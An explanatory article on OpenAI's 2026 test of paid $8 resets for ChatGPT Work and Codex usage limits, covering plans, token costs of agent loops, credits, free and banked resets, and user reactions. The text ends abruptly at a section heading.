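# OpenAI's Test of Paid Resets for ChatGPT Usage Limits

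## Plans, limits and credits in ChatGPT before August 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI offered some ChatGPT subscribers who had used up their weekly allowance the option to pay $8 to restore it immediately. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI is testing a pay-to-reset limits feature* that one of them had posted a screenshot of the offer on Reddit. According to the Taiwanese technology site KOCPC, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was exploring ways for some users at their limits to buy more usage. The allowance covers ChatGPT Work and Codex, but not ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

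### The plans, and what Work and Codex do

ChatGPT is OpenAI's AI assistant. Anyone can use it for free, and OpenAI sells monthly subscriptions with higher usage limits and extra features. The table shows the plans available to individuals in summer 2026. It is based on OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* as of June, except for the price of the most expensive plan, which comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI's new $100 ChatGPT Pro plan targets Claude Max* (2026).

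| Plan | Price per month | Codex allowance | Estimated messages per five hours with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | $8 | For light coding tasks | – |
| Plus | $20 | The base for comparison | 15–80 |
| Pro | $100 | 5 times Plus | 80–400 |
| Pro | $200 | 20 times Plus | 300–1,600 |

GPT-5.5 was one of OpenAI's newest models that June, but later models have replaced it. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* now lists a Pro 500 plan at $500 a month.

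Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. An agent is a program that lets an AI model act as well as answer. Codex reads the files of a software project, edits them, runs commands and checks the results. Work, which OpenAI launched on 9 July 2026, does something similar for office tasks. OpenAI's launch announcement, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), describes an agent that can gather information across a user's apps, produce spreadsheets, slides and documents, and keep working on a project for hours. By the launch, more than 5 million people were using Codex each week, over a million of them for something other than software.

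Work and Codex share one allowance. OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* explains that image generation, file uploads and voice in ordinary ChatGPT have separate limits with their own reset times. Reaching a limit such as "50 images in the last day" therefore uses none of the allowance that the $8 offer applied to.

### Why an agent uses so much more than a chat

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, small units that each have a number in the model's vocabulary. The model takes in a sequence of these numbers (the input tokens) and produces new ones (the output tokens), which software turns back into text. Every input and output token requires some computation.

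A question in a chat usually needs one pass through the model, or a few, while an agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, describes the steps. Codex sends the model a prompt containing its instructions and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. Codex runs the command, adds the result to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls, and the prompt for each one contains everything that came before it.

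The arithmetic is worth doing once. If the first prompt has P tokens and each round adds d more, then n rounds send the model

nP + d × n(n − 1)/2

input tokens in all. Take a first prompt of 10,000 tokens, 1,000 new tokens per round and 100 rounds (invented figures, but not wild ones). The total comes to 5.95 million input tokens, for a user who typed one request. The second term grows with the square of n, so doubling the length of an already long task makes it nearly four times as heavy.

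OpenAI recovers much of this through prompt caching. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so the servers can reuse their earlier work on that part. Bolin says that the computation needed to run the model then grows in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than its square. OpenAI's credit rates put cached input at a tenth of the price of fresh input. In the example, 109,000 tokens are fresh and about 5.84 million are cached if the cache works every time, so the input costs as much as 693,000 fresh tokens. That is less than an eighth of the price without caching, but still a large bill. The cache can also fail, for instance when a user switches models in the middle of a conversation, and the servers then have to process the prompt again.

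In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the tokens used by coding agents and by chats about code. They ran OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with eight different models on 500 real software problems, and had each model try each problem four times. On average, a task took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code, and input tokens accounted for most of the cost even with caching. The exact multiple probably doesn't carry over to Codex, which is a different agent, and the two OpenAI models in the study were among those that used fewer tokens. But even if the multiple for Codex were much smaller, a task would still use far more tokens than a chat.

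The same study shows why a limit on the number of messages would work badly. When a model attempted the same problem four times, the attempt that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the one that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Experts' ratings of a problem's difficulty only weakly predicted its token use. The models also predicted their own token use poorly and tended to guess too low. If OpenAI counted messages, a one-line correction would use as much of the allowance as an afternoon of rewriting, and people would have a reason to pack as much as possible into each message.

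The message ranges in the table are only estimates, and the top of each range is about five times the bottom. Users see a percentage that falls as they use tokens, at a rate that also depends on the model. In June, OpenAI estimated that Plus users could send 60 to 350 messages per five hours with GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, and 15 to 80 with GPT-5.5.

### The five-hour limit and the weekly limit

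Where a plan has both a five-hour and a weekly limit, the user can continue only while some usage remains under each. The five-hour period starts when the user sends a first message in Work or Codex after the previous period has ended, according to OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex*. A user who sends that message at 10 a.m. starts a period that ends at 3 p.m., and the next period begins only when they send another message after that. The weekly period works in much the same way over seven days. After a paid reset, for example, it begins with the user's next request, according to OpenAI's *Paid weekly Work and Codex rate limit resets*.

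Each piece of work counts against both allowances. But the allowances differ in size and their periods end at different times, as OpenAI's *How resets work in Codex* points out, so the two percentages diverge.

A Plus subscriber whose weekly period began on Monday at 9 a.m. might have 8% of their weekly allowance left on Thursday at 2 p.m. If they send a message then, it opens a new five-hour period with its allowance at 100%. If a full five-hour allowance equals a quarter of the weekly one (the true ratio may be different), using 32% of it uses up the remaining 8% of the weekly allowance. If the subscriber reaches that point by 3:30 p.m., the screen shows 68% left for the five hours and 0% for the week.

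They can't use the 68%, and the end of the five-hour period at 7 p.m. doesn't help either. The next scheduled refresh of the weekly allowance is on Monday at 9 a.m., almost 90 hours after they ran out. They can still finish the turn that was under way, which OpenAI generally allows in Codex when a user reaches a limit, subject to fair-use rules.

Users who exhaust the five-hour limit but not the weekly one have a much shorter wait. A user in the *Codex Rate Limits Discussion Thread* on OpenAI's forum reported having 0% of the five-hour limit and 5% of the weekly limit left. That person had to wait a few hours at most before using the last 5%.

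For part of the summer, Plus subscribers had only a weekly limit. On 12 July Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex and ChatGPT engineering at OpenAI, announced that the company was temporarily removing the five-hour limit on Plus, Business and Pro, in a post quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). The five-hour limit returned for Plus on 25 August but stayed off for the two Pro plans. Mendes quotes Sottiaux's two reasons for restoring it in *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users*. Sottiaux said that the limit spreads the load on OpenAI's computers, which helps the company keep the weekly allowance generous. He also said that Plus subscribers, many of them casual or new, had been accidentally using up a week's allowance and then not understanding what had happened.

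The second reason seems right, judging by a forum thread called *Has the 5-hour usage session been removed from Codex CLI?*. One user there complained that the five-hour limit would not reset after five hours and that Codex kept showing a six-day wait, but they had reached the weekly limit. They found it hard to believe that one normal session could use up a week's allowance, and objected that they could see neither its exact size nor how much of it each session had used. Their confusion is understandable, given how much token use varies from task to task.

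### Credits

Before August 2026, subscribers who reached a usage limit could already pay to continue by buying credits, which are a prepaid balance. OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* sets out the current terms. Once the included allowance runs out, further use draws on credits automatically, and telling the assistant to "ask me before using credits" does not add an approval step. One balance covers Codex, Work and the ChatGPT features for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The balance can fall below zero when several tasks run at once, and the next purchase may first go toward covering the shortfall.

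Credits last 12 months from purchase, or 180 days if bought in Japan after 13 November 2026. OpenAI does not normally refund them. Buyers cannot transfer them or use them to pay for OpenAI's API, the separate service through which developers use its models.

When OpenAI introduced credits for Codex, 1,000 credits cost $40, or $0.04 each, according to a user's post on the company's forum titled *ChatGPT codex usage*. The price appears to be the same now. OpenAI charges for use in Word, Excel and PowerPoint at its API rates, converted into credits, so dividing the API list price in dollars by the rate in credits gives the value of one credit. The API list prices used here come from IntuitionLabs' *ChatGPT API Pricing*.

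| Model | Credits per million tokens (input / output) | API list price per million tokens (input / output) | Implied price of a credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50 / 300 | $2 / $12 | $0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 / 500 | $4 / $20 | $0.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 250 / 1,250 | $10 / $50 | $0.04 |

All six divisions give four cents per credit. The price may differ slightly by region, and the checkout page shows the final figure. The Plus subscriber who opened the forum thread about the missing five-hour limit had a display that read "Weekly limit: 0% left" and "Credits: 341". At four cents each, those credits were worth about $13.64.

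OpenAI used to charge credits by the message. On 2 April 2026 it began moving to rates per million tokens, starting with business customers. Plus and Pro subscribers were still waiting for the change in June. Under the older rates, an average message to GPT-5.5 for a task running on the user's own computer cost about 14 credits, or 56 cents.

### The April change and the gap above Plus

People had long wanted an option between Plus and Pro. In 2025, when Pro cost $200 and there was no plan between the two, a subscriber who had used up their allowance of o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models, asked on the company's forum *Why can't Plus users pay $20 more*. They thought they could only wait, pay ten times as much, or open a second account and lose the history in the first. They had spent $30 on a competitor's model and regretted it.

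On 9 April 2026 OpenAI added the $100 Pro plan, at the same price as a plan from its rival Anthropic. It came with five times the Codex allowance of Plus, raised to ten times until 31 May as a launch promotion. Plus changed on the same day. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds New $100/Month ChatGPT Subscription Tier for Heavier Codex Use*, OpenAI said it was "rebalancing" Codex usage on Plus to support more sessions across the week instead of longer ones in a single day. An earlier promotion that had given Plus subscribers extra Codex usage also ended that day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI debuts new $100 ChatGPT Pro plan for heavy users*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Pro $100 tier with 5x usage limits for Codex* noted that OpenAI's pricing page showed lower usage ranges than before.

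For somebody who needed a lot of Codex every week, the new plan was plainly good news, since the next step up now cost $80 more a month where it had cost $180. It helped much less if you ran out once in a while. OpenAI itself described Plus as suited to "select projects throughout the week", in OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Pro?*, and a person who uses it that way may have one bad week in a month when a project overruns. They need perhaps one more week's allowance. The $100 plan would sell them four more Plus allowances for the whole month, and at no discount: for Codex usage alone, both plans work out at $20 per Plus-sized allowance. (The $200 plan works out at $10.)

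Credits suited occasional overruns because a person could buy them when needed and keep the rest for later, but they were expensive. For $20, the monthly price of Plus, a person got 500 credits, enough for about 36 average messages to GPT-5.5 at the June rate of 14 credits a message. OpenAI estimated that Plus itself allowed 15 to 80 such messages in a single five-hour period, so $20 of credits added roughly one more period of use.

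A subscriber who found that too expensive could switch to a smaller model earlier in the week to make the allowance last, or wait for the scheduled refresh. Some also had a banked reset, a free reset stored on the account for later use. A reply that August in the forum thread *How banked reset works in Codex?* confirmed that OpenAI did not sell banked resets and referred the user back to credits.

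## Free resets, April to August 2026

OpenAI gave away resets for months before it sold any. On 7 April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on the social network X that Codex had reached 3 million weekly users and that OpenAI was resetting usage limits to celebrate. He said it would do so again for each additional million users, up to 10 million. In *Codex franchit les 3 millions d’utilisateurs* (2026), KultureGeek saw a commercial motive, since Anthropic was tightening access to its own coding agent, Claude Code, at busy times. Two weeks later Altman (2026) announced that Codex had reached 4 million users and that OpenAI was resetting limits again.

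These were global resets, which OpenAI applies to many accounts at once. Users don't need to do anything and may not hear about the reset. It restores their allowance to 100% and restarts the weekly period.

Milestones explain only some of the resets. Codex Resets, a public tracker, collects Thibault Sottiaux's reset announcements from X. He reset limits for the launch of the $100 plan, after a ten-minute outage in April, and after three small incidents within 24 hours in early June. He also announced a reset in April to celebrate "a good week", joking that resets cost money but the vibes were good. In May users noticed their limits draining faster. OpenAI traced this to a change that had made the prompt cache less effective in long sessions, fixed the fault, and reset everyone's limits.

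A reset after a fault sometimes only restores what subscribers were owed. In the forum thread *Abnormal Codex Pro weekly usage metering after allowance refresh*, a Pro subscriber said that three or four questions had used up a whole week's allowance. OpenAI fixed the problem and reset everyone's limits, and the subscriber replied that this only gave them what they were already entitled to. That seems fair, but the same reset gave most of a free week to anyone who had used up their allowance normally.

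By mid-July the tracker had counted 35 resets since about September 2025, including some banked ones. They were 8.9 days apart on average, with one gap of almost 68 days, but 28 of the 35 fell between early March and 17 July, roughly one every five days. A later page on the same site, Codex Resets' *Tibo's 28-day Codex challenge*, follows Sottiaux's attempt in October to deliver either an improvement or a reset every day. Resets came on six of the first 13 days, one of them banked.

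### How a free reset can leave a user worse off

In April a Plus subscriber asked on OpenAI's forum why their weekly count had started over. They had saved about 35% of their allowance for the last day of the week, planning to use it up and continue the next day with a new one, but the reset for 4 million users came first. Another member replied that an early reset was "strictly better" than none.

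A reset changes the next refresh date as well as the percentage on the screen. Suppose a subscriber's weekly period starts on Monday at 9 a.m. They use 20% of their limit by Thursday and save the other 80% for a project that will last from Saturday to Tuesday. They expect to use the 80% over the weekend and a fresh 100% on Monday and Tuesday, for a total of 180% in four days.

On Friday OpenAI resets everyone's weekly limit. The subscriber now has 100%, and a new weekly period begins when they start work on Saturday at 9 a.m. The Monday refresh no longer happens, so they have 100% for the whole project instead of 180%. The next refresh comes a week after they started. The table shows the most they could have used since the first Monday, ignoring the five-hour limit.

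| By the end of | Without the reset | With the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, week 1 | 100% | 120% |
| Tuesday, week 2 | 200% | 120% |
| Saturday, week 2 | 200% | 220% |

From then on the subscriber is 80 points behind the old schedule for five days of each week and 20 points ahead for the other two. More generally, take someone with a share q of the allowance left and r days until the old refresh. After the reset they are behind by q for 7 − r days of each week and ahead by 1 − q for r days. The average effect, as a share of a weekly allowance, is

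r/7 − q

So a person who always uses their full allowance gains from a reset, on average, if the share of the allowance left is smaller than the share of the week left. Someone who has run out halfway through the week gains half an allowance. The subscriber in the example loses about half an allowance (2/7 − 0.8 = −0.51).

In *About Tibo's Resets*, the Substack writer zrainbow objects to this kind of averaging because people don't use Codex evenly. The essay says a reset tops up the user's allowance, which can't hurt, but also moves the next refresh date, which can. For example, a user might have a full allowance, a refresh due on day 3 and two jobs that each need 80% of the allowance. A reset today moves the refresh to day 7. If the jobs arrive on days 2 and 4, the user can now do only the first, though the old schedule allowed both. If they arrive on days 6 and 8, the user can do both,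 though the old schedule allowed only one. The effect of a reset therefore depends on whether the user's planned work still fits. A user who never comes near the limit loses nothing.

Some real cases resemble the first example. In *Questions about an unexpected Codex usage reset and new quota period*, jiaobinshi (2026), a subscriber to the $100 plan, reported having about 70% of their allowance left on 3 June, with a refresh due on 7 June. The next day they had 100%, but the refresh had moved to 11 June. A support reply confirmed that the new allowance replaced the old balance. If jiaobinshi had planned to use their full allowance, the reset added 30 points on 4 June but left them 70 points behind from 7 to 11 June.

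The problem is worse when a subscription is about to end. The user who started *The “Free” Non-Banked Codex Reset May Have Reduced My Total Usage* had 77% of their weekly allowance left on 14 July when a reset moved their next refresh from 19 to 21 July. Their subscription ended on 10 August, so the last refresh, which they had expected on 9 August, would now come a day too late, on 11 August. That refresh would have given them only one day of use, so losing it mattered mainly if they could use most of a week's allowance in a day, as some people could that July because there was no five-hour limit.

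Another person in the thread, who was new to Codex, kept seeing the allowance return to 100% and concluded that it reset every day. They used up the week's allowance in one day before discovering the mistake. Replies in the thread mentioned a fix, but according to OpenAI's current help page, a global reset can still replace the old refresh date.

Much of the anger was about communication. People who didn't follow Sottiaux on X had no way to learn why their dates had changed. One forum member wondered if the complaints were partly about control, because people who plan carefully may resent finding that they didn't need to. I think that explains some of the irritation, but not the cases where the planned work no longer fitted.

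### Banked resets in June

On 11 June, OpenAI began letting people choose when to reset their limits. Android Authority's *You can now beat ChatGPT Codex rate limits, if you have friends* reported that users on Go, Plus, Pro and Business would each get one free banked reset. Plus and Pro subscribers could earn up to three more by inviting friends to Codex between 11 and 24 June. Both people received a reset when the friend sent a first message. The guide *Codex Free Rate-Limit Resets* (2026) put the maximum at four resets and recommended saving them for a week when the allowance was nearly gone.

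Under OpenAI's *Codex Referral Promotions*, a banked reset expires 30 days after the user receives it, unless the offer sets a different deadline. Users can't sell banked resets or give them away.

The forum member who announced the feature in *Flexible Rate Limit Resets for Codex* credited the users who had complained about badly timed resets. Banked resets address most of that complaint because the schedule stays the same until the user applies one, but applying one still moves the refresh date. One subscriber in the July thread used several promotional resets, then found on the day their subscription renewed that they had paid for another month and had 0% of their usage left. They said they wouldn't have used the resets if OpenAI had explained this clearly.

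Some people never got the free reset. A Plus subscriber who had used Codex for about ten months looked for it on Linux and in the extension for the code editor VS Code, and later received a reset only by inviting a friend. A Pro subscriber on Windows could see the invitation offer but no reset. Others found theirs after installing the desktop app, so a few of these complaints may have come from people looking in the wrong place. That doesn't explain the Pro subscriber's missing reset, because they already had the latest version.

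In the same thread, one commenter guessed that the button might be there to keep people happy with Codex, or that it might be a "buy a boost" feature with no way to pay yet. Android Authority also thought that selling single resets or bundles was an obvious next step. OpenAI had now built a reset that users could save and use on demand, so it was easy to imagine the company charging for one.

At the end of June, OpenAI was investigating reports that Codex was using up allowances too quickly. Sottiaux announced three global resets within a few days and added a banked reset to the third. He said there had been no single central cause.

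### July: GPT-5.6 and the end of the five-hour limit

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Work on 9 July, according to WAM's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 model family, Work tool* (2026), and the following week had more resets than any earlier week in the tracker's log. The dates below come mostly from Woolf's *What's the deal with all the random weekly quota resets for agents* (2026), and the occasions for the resets come from Sottiaux's posts. IT之家's *OpenAI Codex、ChatGPT Work暂时取消部分订阅5小时使用限制* (2026) reports a global reset on 12 July that is missing from both Woolf's list and the tracker, so their counts may be slightly low.

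| Date | Type | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Global | Launch of GPT-5.6 and Work |
| 10 July | Global, twice | The day after the launch |
| 12 July | Global | 6 million users |
| 12 July | Banked, for 500,000 users | A problem with some earlier banked resets |
| 13 July | Banked | 7 million users |
| 14 July | Global | 8 million users |
| 15 July | Global | 9 million users |
| 17 July | Global | None in particular |

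The milestones came so quickly partly because OpenAI had changed what it counted. Altman's April promise covered weekly users of Codex, while in July Sottiaux counted active users of Codex and Work together. Later that month, NDTV's *OpenAI's Agents Reach 10 Million Users After ChatGPT Work Debut* reported the 10 million mark, the last milestone in the series Altman had promised.

OpenAI announced the global reset of 12 July in the same post that suspended the five-hour limit. Clubic's *OpenAI fait sauter la limite de 5 heures* noted that the post gave no date for the limit's return. OpenAI was also trying to make the weekly allowance last longer. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is learning from Gemini's trouble with usage limits* (2026), more efficient processing gave users about 10% more use of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version. OpenAI also cut the maximum context, the amount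 of text the model can take in at once, from 372,000 tokens to 272,000, which limits how much of the allowance each round of an agent's work can use.

A reset was worth far more to someone who now used up the whole week's allowance on Monday than it had been when the five-hour limit forced them to spread out their work.

Max Woolf, a data scientist at BuzzFeed, had the opposite problem. He had moved from the $20 plan to the $100 plan and tried to use his full allowance each week. He valued a full weekly reset at $25, a quarter of the monthly price. But almost every reset after the GPT-5.6 launch came when he had at least half his allowance left, which felt like wasting about $12. He set phone reminders for refresh times, kept the usage page open, and looked for new projects so that he could use the allowance before the next reset wiped out the balance. Before the launch he had even considered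 using everything on the older GPT-5.5 and gambling on a reset. (He didn't, and the reset came.)

Woolf suggested, in what he called a cynical explanation, that heavy users who run out may try a competitor, and a reset keeps them from leaving. The timing fits that explanation, since several companies released strong models in July, but it also fits the launch and the user milestones. Woolf added that if resets kept coming this often, he would have a reason to go back to the $20 plan. Sottiaux ran a poll on X asking whether there were too many resets.

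As zrainbow points out, giving everyone a reset costs OpenAI less than it sounds. If three people on the same plan have 0%, 80% and 100% of their allowance left, a global reset restores a total of 1.2 allowances, not three, and OpenAI pays only for the part they then use. Most of the benefit goes to people who have run out and still have work to do.

By August people were trying to predict resets. One website, *Codex Reset Today*, publishes a percentage chance that another is coming. On 8 August Sottiaux reset all paid accounts and promised a second reset for Monday, 10 August. Some users had run out that day and were delighted, while others still had their full allowance and gained nothing. One developer asked whether he should use up his allowance before Monday on projects he didn't need, because he would otherwise lose it.

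Even then, subscribers could not rely on getting a free reset when they needed one. A $100-plan subscriber who made animations with Codex wrote in *Codex limits spark frustration among subscribers* that their allowance ran out two days after a reset on 9 August. Their next refresh was on 20 August.

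## The $8 reset offer of August 2026

Around 11 August, two Reddit users reported that ChatGPT was offering to sell them a reset. ThenLayer5977, who had used up their weekly allowance, posted a screenshot in the official ChatGPT subreddit. According to Tom's Guide, a button had appeared that read "Pay $8 to reset". AmandasGameAccount asked in the Codex subreddit, "They let you pay $8 for a weekly reset now?" *Almost out of weekly quota?* (2026), an article by King of Computer Media in KOCPC's English edition, includes AmandasGameAccount's post and describes a Plus subscriber who logged in with nothing left for the week and found a black button.

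By 12 August, an OpenAI spokesperson had commented to Business Insider on letting some users who reach their limits buy more usage, and outlets in several countries repeated the comment. The Israeli news site Srugim reported in *OpenAI בוחנת תשלום נוסף למנויים ב-ChatGPT Plus* that the spokesperson described this as part of a wider effort to make OpenAI's products more accessible and useful.

OpenAI confirmed less than the headlines implied. The spokesperson's comment, as outlets reported it, did not mention a price, a reset or Codex. Taken literally, it would also describe the credits OpenAI was already selling to people at their limits. It counts as confirmation only because the spokesperson was commenting on the button, and the details have to come from other sources.

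| Question | Answer in August | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What did it cost? | $8 | Users' posts |
| When did it appear? | After the weekly allowance ran out | Users' posts |
| Who could buy it? | Some users at their limits | OpenAI's spokesperson |
| What did the buyer get? | 100% at once, with the next refresh about seven days later | Srugim and King of Computer Media; OpenAI's later terms agree |
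| How many accounts had the offer? | OpenAI did not say | – |
| How did OpenAI choose them? | OpenAI did not say | – |
| How long would the test last? | OpenAI did not say | – |

OpenAI now says it offers paid resets to "selected" Plus and Pro accounts. Under its terms, availability depends partly on the plan and the billing country. Those rules came later and may not describe how OpenAI picked accounts in August.

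Some people were already asking to buy resets. In August 2026, a new Codex user who had switched from Claude found the $100 plan too small for a big project, upgraded to the $200 plan and used up the week's allowance overnight. They then asked on OpenAI's forum how to get banked resets and what they cost. The reply in *How banked reset works in Codex?* pointed them to credits and didn't mention the $8 reset. The person who replied may not have known about the test, or the test may not have covered the $200 plan. The August reports mention only Plus subscribers.

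In a 12 August post reproduced by King of Computer Media, Sottiaux said the company had been silent since passing 10 million users and added, "Little surprise for you tomorrow." This gave subscribers who had the button a reason to hesitate, and those who had followed his posts all summer might well have waited another day before spending the $8.

### A wait of days, for Work and Codex only

The $8 reset applied to the weekly allowance on ChatGPT Plus, which had no five-hour limit at the time. Internet Info Agency's *OpenAI Launches $8 Paid Reset for ChatGPT Plus Users* (2026) incorrectly reported on 12 August that the payment let users skip an automatic recovery period of about five hours.

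The dates of the free resets give a rough minimum for the real wait. After the global reset of 8 August, a subscriber who ran out on 11 or 12 August could expect no scheduled refresh before 15 August. If they also received the second reset, promised for 10 August, the earliest date was 17 August. Paying $8 therefore saved them a wait of at least three days, and possibly almost a week.

The mistake may have come from the way OpenAI described resets. King of Computer Media explains that a "full reset" restores the weekly allowance and also removes a wait of up to five hours, which makes sense on a plan with both limits. Somebody condensing that explanation could easily have mentioned only the five-hour wait. Srugim was more careful and wrote that the normal wait might be a few hours or last until the next weekly refresh. Both are possible, because a user can run out of the weekly allowance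 just hours before it refreshes.

Other reports made the offer sound broader than it was. Ordinary chat had its own limits, so subscribers who ran out of Work and Codex usage could still chat. But Begeek's *Les limites de ChatGPT pourraient bientôt être contournées* ("ChatGPT's limits could soon be bypassed", 2026) presents the reset as a way to keep using ChatGPT without waiting, and S2P Mag's *ChatGPT teste un reset payant de ses quotas* refers to paying to resume using ChatGPT. A reader could conclude that these subscribers couldn't ask ChatGPT even a simple question until they paid or waited.

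The description would be more accurate now, because OpenAI has since moved Plus, Pro and Business to a single allowance for ChatGPT and Codex. But according to TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'*, ordinary Instant conversations don't count against it, while more demanding reasoning tasks do.

King of Computer Media also concluded that $8 was a considerable saving, citing an estimate by users that a week of Codex on Pro is worth $25 to $50. But the button refilled a Plus allowance, and Pro allowances are five or 20 times as large.

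### The comparison with mobile games

Tom's Guide and Begeek both compared the $8 offer to the energy meters in many free mobile games. Each attempt at a level uses up energy, which refills slowly unless the player pays to refill it at once. Elton Jones, who wrote the Tom's Guide article and has covered video games for years, found the two systems strikingly similar and called both "money-hungry".

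OpenAI sets the size of the allowance, the length of the period and the price of a reset. The button to buy a reset appears when the allowance reaches zero, when the user may be halfway through a piece of work, and whatever they buy is gone within about a week. The screen also shows a meter. zrainbow observes that a Codex allowance falls during use, whereas a taxi meter rises during the ride, and that users gradually shift from asking whether a task is worth doing to asking whether they can use up the whole allowance.

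The free resets strengthen the resemblance. OpenAI had repeatedly reset everyone's usage limits to celebrate gaining another million users, so it evidently had enough computing power in those weeks to let people keep using ChatGPT.

The largest difference is the seller's cost per refill. A mobile game runs mostly on the player's phone, so a few extra turns cost its maker almost nothing. Codex's models run on OpenAI's servers, and a person who has just paid to reset a used-up allowance will probably use them heavily. For this reason, zrainbow treats an allowance as a rule for admitting people to shared computing power, rather than as tokens the subscriber already owns.

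That explains why extra use costs money, but it explains the wait less well. If the servers were full, selling instant resets would add to the load, because buyers would start work immediately. Sottiaux did cite the load on OpenAI's computers as a reason for the five-hour limit, which spreads work across the day. The weekly limit seems instead to cap how much computing a $20 subscription can use, and OpenAI can afford to raise that cap for somebody who pays more. If so, the wait has more to do with the price of the plan than with crowded servers, and the comparison is partly right about the wait, though wrong about the cost of the refill.

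A Plus subscriber could also buy credits or upgrade to Pro, which is more options than a player with an empty meter usually has. Credits could be worse for the user than a reset, though. In a forum thread called *How OpenAI lost a paying customer over $160 it refuses to explain*, a Codex user describes working against a deadline on 14 July and seeing a message to add credits to continue. They bought 1,000 credits four times in 96 minutes, for $193.60 in total. Each purchase lasted about 40 minutes, because Codex kept sending the model a very long working context that the user had to rebuild after an outage. The user complained of getting no warning that they were spending about a dollar a minute.

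This is one angry customer's account, but it suggests that the pressure comes from reaching the usage limit in the middle of urgent work, regardless of what the company then sells. With a fixed-price reset, the customer would at least have known the cost before starting.

A game designer can set the timer with refill sales in mind from the start. OpenAI had a weekly limit before it sold any resets, so the limit can't simply be a device for selling them. But it should worry subscribers that once resets bring in money, OpenAI could sell more of them by shrinking the allowance. Nothing from August shows OpenAI shrinking it for that reason, and the company was giving resets away in the same week. Some users still suspect it. In TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’*, which covers the later change to a single allowance, a commenter who had used up a five-hour allowance in 30 minutes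 guessed that OpenAI was "testing our dependence and willingness to pay more".

### What Claude, Cursor and Google offered

Tom's Guide described OpenAI's approach as completely different from its rivals'. Users of Anthropic's Claude could buy extra credits instead of waiting for a reset. Cursor, an AI code editor, let people pay to continue after reaching their monthly limit. Google had introduced extra credits for AI Pro and Ultra subscribers who ran out of Gemini usage.

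OpenAI sold credits too, but it seems to have been the only company trying paid resets. As S2P Mag explains, a credit buyer gets a set amount of extra use, while a reset buyer pays to have the limit itself put back to the start.

If a task needs five times as many tokens as expected, a credit buyer pays five times as much. A reset buyer still pays $8, as long as the task fits within the new allowance, and OpenAI bears the extra cost. But credits stay in the account until the owner needs them, whereas any part of a reset left unused at the next refresh is lost. Credits are therefore better for someone who needs another half hour to finish a report, and a reset is better for someone with days of work ahead.

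The length of the period also matters. A Cursor user who reaches a monthly limit after ten days has to wait almost three weeks, so it is harder to do without a way to pay to continue. With a weekly limit, people whose work isn't urgent can realistically wait.

Companies were also giving usage away. Internet Info Agency reported that Anthropic was giving Claude users promotional credits and, in some cases, substantial free usage, and that OpenAI had begun offering Plus free to college students. Srugim connected the $8 experiment to this competition, especially for developers and other heavy users. The connection is plausible, since a developer who can't use Codex for four days could try Claude in the meantime, and $8 is little enough that some would pay it to avoid switching.

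### Free chat and the return of the five-hour limit

The offer came as OpenAI was changing limits across ChatGPT. On 6 August, the company announced unlimited text chats for Free users, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the default model, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers*. Within about a week of that announcement, it also started charging some $20 subscribers for more agent use. The two decisions are consistent because an agent uses many more tokens than a chat.

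OpenAI relied on larger allowances and credits for companies. On 10 August, it introduced Premium seats on its Business plan. A company can mix these with Standard seats according to how much each employee uses ChatGPT. If staff still reach a limit, the company can add credits to a shared pool. As an introductory offer, OpenAI promised the first 10,000 eligible customers $100 in credits for each Premium seat, up to $500.

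The five-hour limit returned on 25 August, tightening usage for Plus subscribers. Sottiaux said in the announcement, quoted by tbreak, that he had mentioned the change "a while ago" and then postponed it, so it doesn't look like a sudden response to the $8 test.

Sottiaux attributed the five-hour limit to the load on OpenAI's computers and accidental overuse. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT Plus is getting throttled again* suggested that OpenAI also wanted a clearer difference between Plus and Pro, since the $100 and $200 plans stayed exempt. Sottiaux promised the exemption only for the coming months, and Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026) took this to mean that Pro could get a five-hour limit later.

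Restoring this limit would have been an odd move if OpenAI had wanted to sell as many resets as possible. The reset button appeared only at 0%, and people who can't use up a week's allowance in one sitting are less likely to get there by accident. But the change also gave Plus subscribers a second kind of wait, which credits could also end.

It also made a paid reset slower to use. Until 25 August, a Plus subscriber could pay $8 and use the whole new allowance in one session. From then on, they had to use it in five-hour portions. If a full five-hour allowance is a quarter of the weekly one, as in the earlier example, the buyer can't start on the last quarter until at least 15 hours after their first message. This delay matters a great deal to someone with a same-day deadline, but little to someone working steadily through the week.

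The paid reset was still easy to miss at that point. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Restores 5-Hour Codex, Work Limits For ChatGPT Plus Users* (2026) listed three options for subscribers who reached either limit: wait, buy credits, or hope for a free or banked reset. The $8 reset was not among them. But by 1 September, OpenAI had published terms for paid resets on both Plus and Pro.

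## How a paid reset works

By 1 September 2026, OpenAI had published terms on its help site explaining who could buy a paid reset, where the option appeared and how a purchase changed the buyer's weekly schedule. Before that, subscribers had to rely on other people's screenshots to learn what a paid reset did. The terms don't include a price, which buyers see only at checkout. OpenAI still links to the terms in its guide to resets, which it updated in late October.

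### Who can buy one, and where

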